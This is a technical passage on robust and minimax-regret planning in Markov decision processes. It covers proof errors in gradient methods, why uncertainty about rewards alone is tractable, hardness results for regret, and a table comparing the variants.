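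The result on evaluation also does not cover every coupled set. In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) consider a norm ball, the set of transition models within a fixed overall distance of a best guess. The older proof relies on sets with many linear constraints, a structure this ball lacks. Kumar and colleagues split the ball into infinitely many rectangular sets, each with a formula for the worst case, and search over those sets. They conclude only that such problems are "potentially tractable", and their algorithms evaluate a given policy instead of finding the best one.

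### Why uncertainty about rewards alone escapes

Kumar and colleagues also repeat a claim that gradient methods reach the best policy for every kind of uncertainty set if a separate procedure supplies the worst-case model. Kitamura and colleagues refute this claim with a counterexample and identify the errors in two earlier proofs.

The inequalities in one proof can hold only if the policy is already optimal, because they require a quantity that cannot be negative to be at most one that cannot be positive. The other proof, in an earlier paper with Kitamura as lead author, confuses a set with its mixtures, and so treats two different games as having the same value. In the first, an opponent picks −1 or 1, then the agent picks any number between −1 and 1 and receives the product, so the agent can always get 1. In the second, the opponent can also pick 0, which is a mixture of −1 and 1, and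 the agent then gets 0.

The error matters because a gradient step can follow a mixture of the worst-case models. The gradient under each of two models may lead to a better policy, while the gradient under their mixture is zero. The method then stops at a poor policy, even though another policy is much better under every model.

When only the rewards are uncertain, the agent cannot get stuck at a policy that every small change makes worse while a better policy exists. Each policy then has a single occupancy measure, and its worst-case return is a minimum of linear functions of that measure, so it is concave. If another policy has a higher worst-case return, moving the occupancy measure slightly towards that policy's measure raises the return, and a small change of policy is enough to do this.

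The same reasoning covers any objective that is concave in the occupancy measure. Kitamura and colleagues show that problems with such objectives are equivalent to cost-robust problems, and their examples include imitation learning and exploration. Smooth ambiguity aversion with an exponential φ is another such objective, because an average of concave functions of the return is concave.

Their bound on the number of steps grows with (1 − γ)⁻¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ when γ is 0.9. Real runs may need far fewer steps, but the linear program is the safer choice when the states fit in a table.

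Uncertain transitions are not a problem either if each policy has only one worst-case transition model. Li shows that when the designer has a finite list of models, this condition holds only if one model is the worst for every policy, so the agent can plan as if that model were the true one. It is not known whether gradient steps always succeed for rectangular sets in which an opponent chooses separately in each state but not for each action, although the robust Bellman recursion solves these problems.

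### Minimising regret

A designer may prefer to compare the robot with the best it could have done. The regret of a policy under a hypothesis is the return of the best policy for that hypothesis minus the policy's own return. The minimax-regret policy minimizes the largest regret across the hypotheses.

In the garden, the best returns are 8 under hypothesis 1, from always mowing, and 3.2 under hypothesis 2, from always trimming. A robot that mows with probability m has a regret of 4.8(1 − m) under hypothesis 1 and 3.2m under hypothesis 2. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, so a robot that minimizes its largest regret mows 60% of the time and has a regret of 1.92, while the maxmin robot never mows.

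Minimizing regret also avoids the zero-point problem. Adding a constant to every reward under one hypothesis changes the robot's return and the best possible return by the same amount, so the regret stays the same. In the lawn example, where the maxmin choice switched to mowing once mowing counted as zero, the minimax-regret robot mows 60% of the time on all three scales.

Minimizing worst-case regret does not remove dynamic inconsistency. In the coin example, the best possible return is 0.7 under either hypothesis, so being bold in both rooms has a regret of 0.2, the lowest any plan can achieve. Playing safe in both has a regret of 0.3. Once the robot is in room A, acting boldly has a regret of 0 under hypothesis 1 and 0.4 under hypothesis 2, while playing safe has a regret of 0.6 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2. A robot that replans there to minimize its worst-case regret acts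 boldly 60% of the time. If it does the same in both rooms, its regret before the toss rises from 0.2 to 0.24.

With a finite list of hypotheses and known transitions, minimax regret is easy to compute. For each hypothesis i, the designer solves an ordinary planning problem to get the best return V_i. She then solves the linear program for the maxmin plan, but minimises the largest shortfall from V_i instead of maximising the lowest return. The result is again a stationary policy, so the robot needs no memory.

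Computing the minimax regret becomes hard when the set of reward functions is described by linear constraints instead of a list. The partition problem, which asks whether given numbers a₁, …, aₙ can be split into two groups with equal sums, shows why. Take the corridor of n rooms again, and let a hypothesis be a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ between −1 and 1 with Σ a_i x_i = 0. Going left in room i pays x_i and going right pays −x_i. An agent that knew the hypothesis would earn Σ |x_i|. This sum equals n only if every x_i is 1 or −1, and the constraint then means that the a_i with x_i = 1 and those with x_i = −1 have equal sums.

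A robot that tosses a fair coin in every room expects to earn 0 under every hypothesis, so its maximum regret is the largest possible value of Σ|x_i|. No policy has a smaller maximum regret, because the set also contains each hypothesis with every sign reversed, and whatever a policy gains under one it loses under the other. The smallest possible maximum regret is therefore n exactly when the list can be split into two groups with equal sums. It is 3 for the numbers 3, 2 and 1, which can be split this way, and 7/3 for 4, 3 and 3, which cannot.

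Over the same set, the maxmin problem is still easy, because finding the worst hypothesis for a fixed policy means minimising a linear function. Maximum regret is harder to compute. The best possible return is a maximum over policies, so regret is convex in the reward function and is largest at a corner of the set, and the set can have exponentially many corners. A designer who wants to minimise regret does better with a list of hypotheses, such as a sample from her posterior, than with a set of constraints.

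Engelen and colleagues study regret when the rewards are known and the transitions are uncertain. They find that, even with rectangular uncertainty, it is hard to check whether a given policy keeps its regret below a threshold and hard to find the best single policy. Without rectangularity, checking one policy is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real numbers. Unlike with uncertain rewards, the worst case need not lie at a corner of the uncertainty set. If a policy can return to the same uncertain choice, its value is a ratio of polynomials in the unknown probability, and its regret can be largest at an irrational probability between the extremes.

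One proposal is to prepare several policies in advance and choose among them as evidence arrives. In one example, an actuator has an unknown slip level between 0 and 1, and the agent can calibrate it to any of nine values. The best single calibration has a maximum regret of 1/4. If the agent ends up using the right one, preparing three calibrations lowers the maximum to 1/16, and preparing five lowers it to 1/64. But finding the best collection of a given size is even harder, and checking a given collection is hard even when the uncertainty is rectangular. The approach also doesn't help a robot that never learns anything about its reward.

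### How each variant compares

The table lists the main variants. Unless otherwise noted, the agent knows the transitions, does not observe rewards, may randomise, and maximises its worst-case expected return.

| Variant | Is memory useful? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled list of reward functions | No | Polynomial, by linear program |
| The same, without randomising | Yes | NP-hard, but practical in the corridor with moderate whole-number rewards |
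| The same, with observed rewards | Yes | Planning over beliefs, which is usually intractable |
| Target for the reward actually collected | Yes, a running total | Grows with the number of possible totals |
| Known rewards, rectangular transition uncertainty | No | Polynomial, by the robust Bellman recursion |
| Coupled list of rewards, rectangular transition uncertainty | Yes | NP-hard to approximate without memory |
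| Known rewards, coupled list of transition models | Yes | NP-hard to approximate without memory |
| Minimax regret, list of reward functions | No | Polynomial, by linear program |
| Minimax regret, rewards given by linear constraints | No | NP-hard |
| Minimax regret, known rewards and uncertain transitions | Yes | NP-hard without memory, even with rectangular uncertainty |
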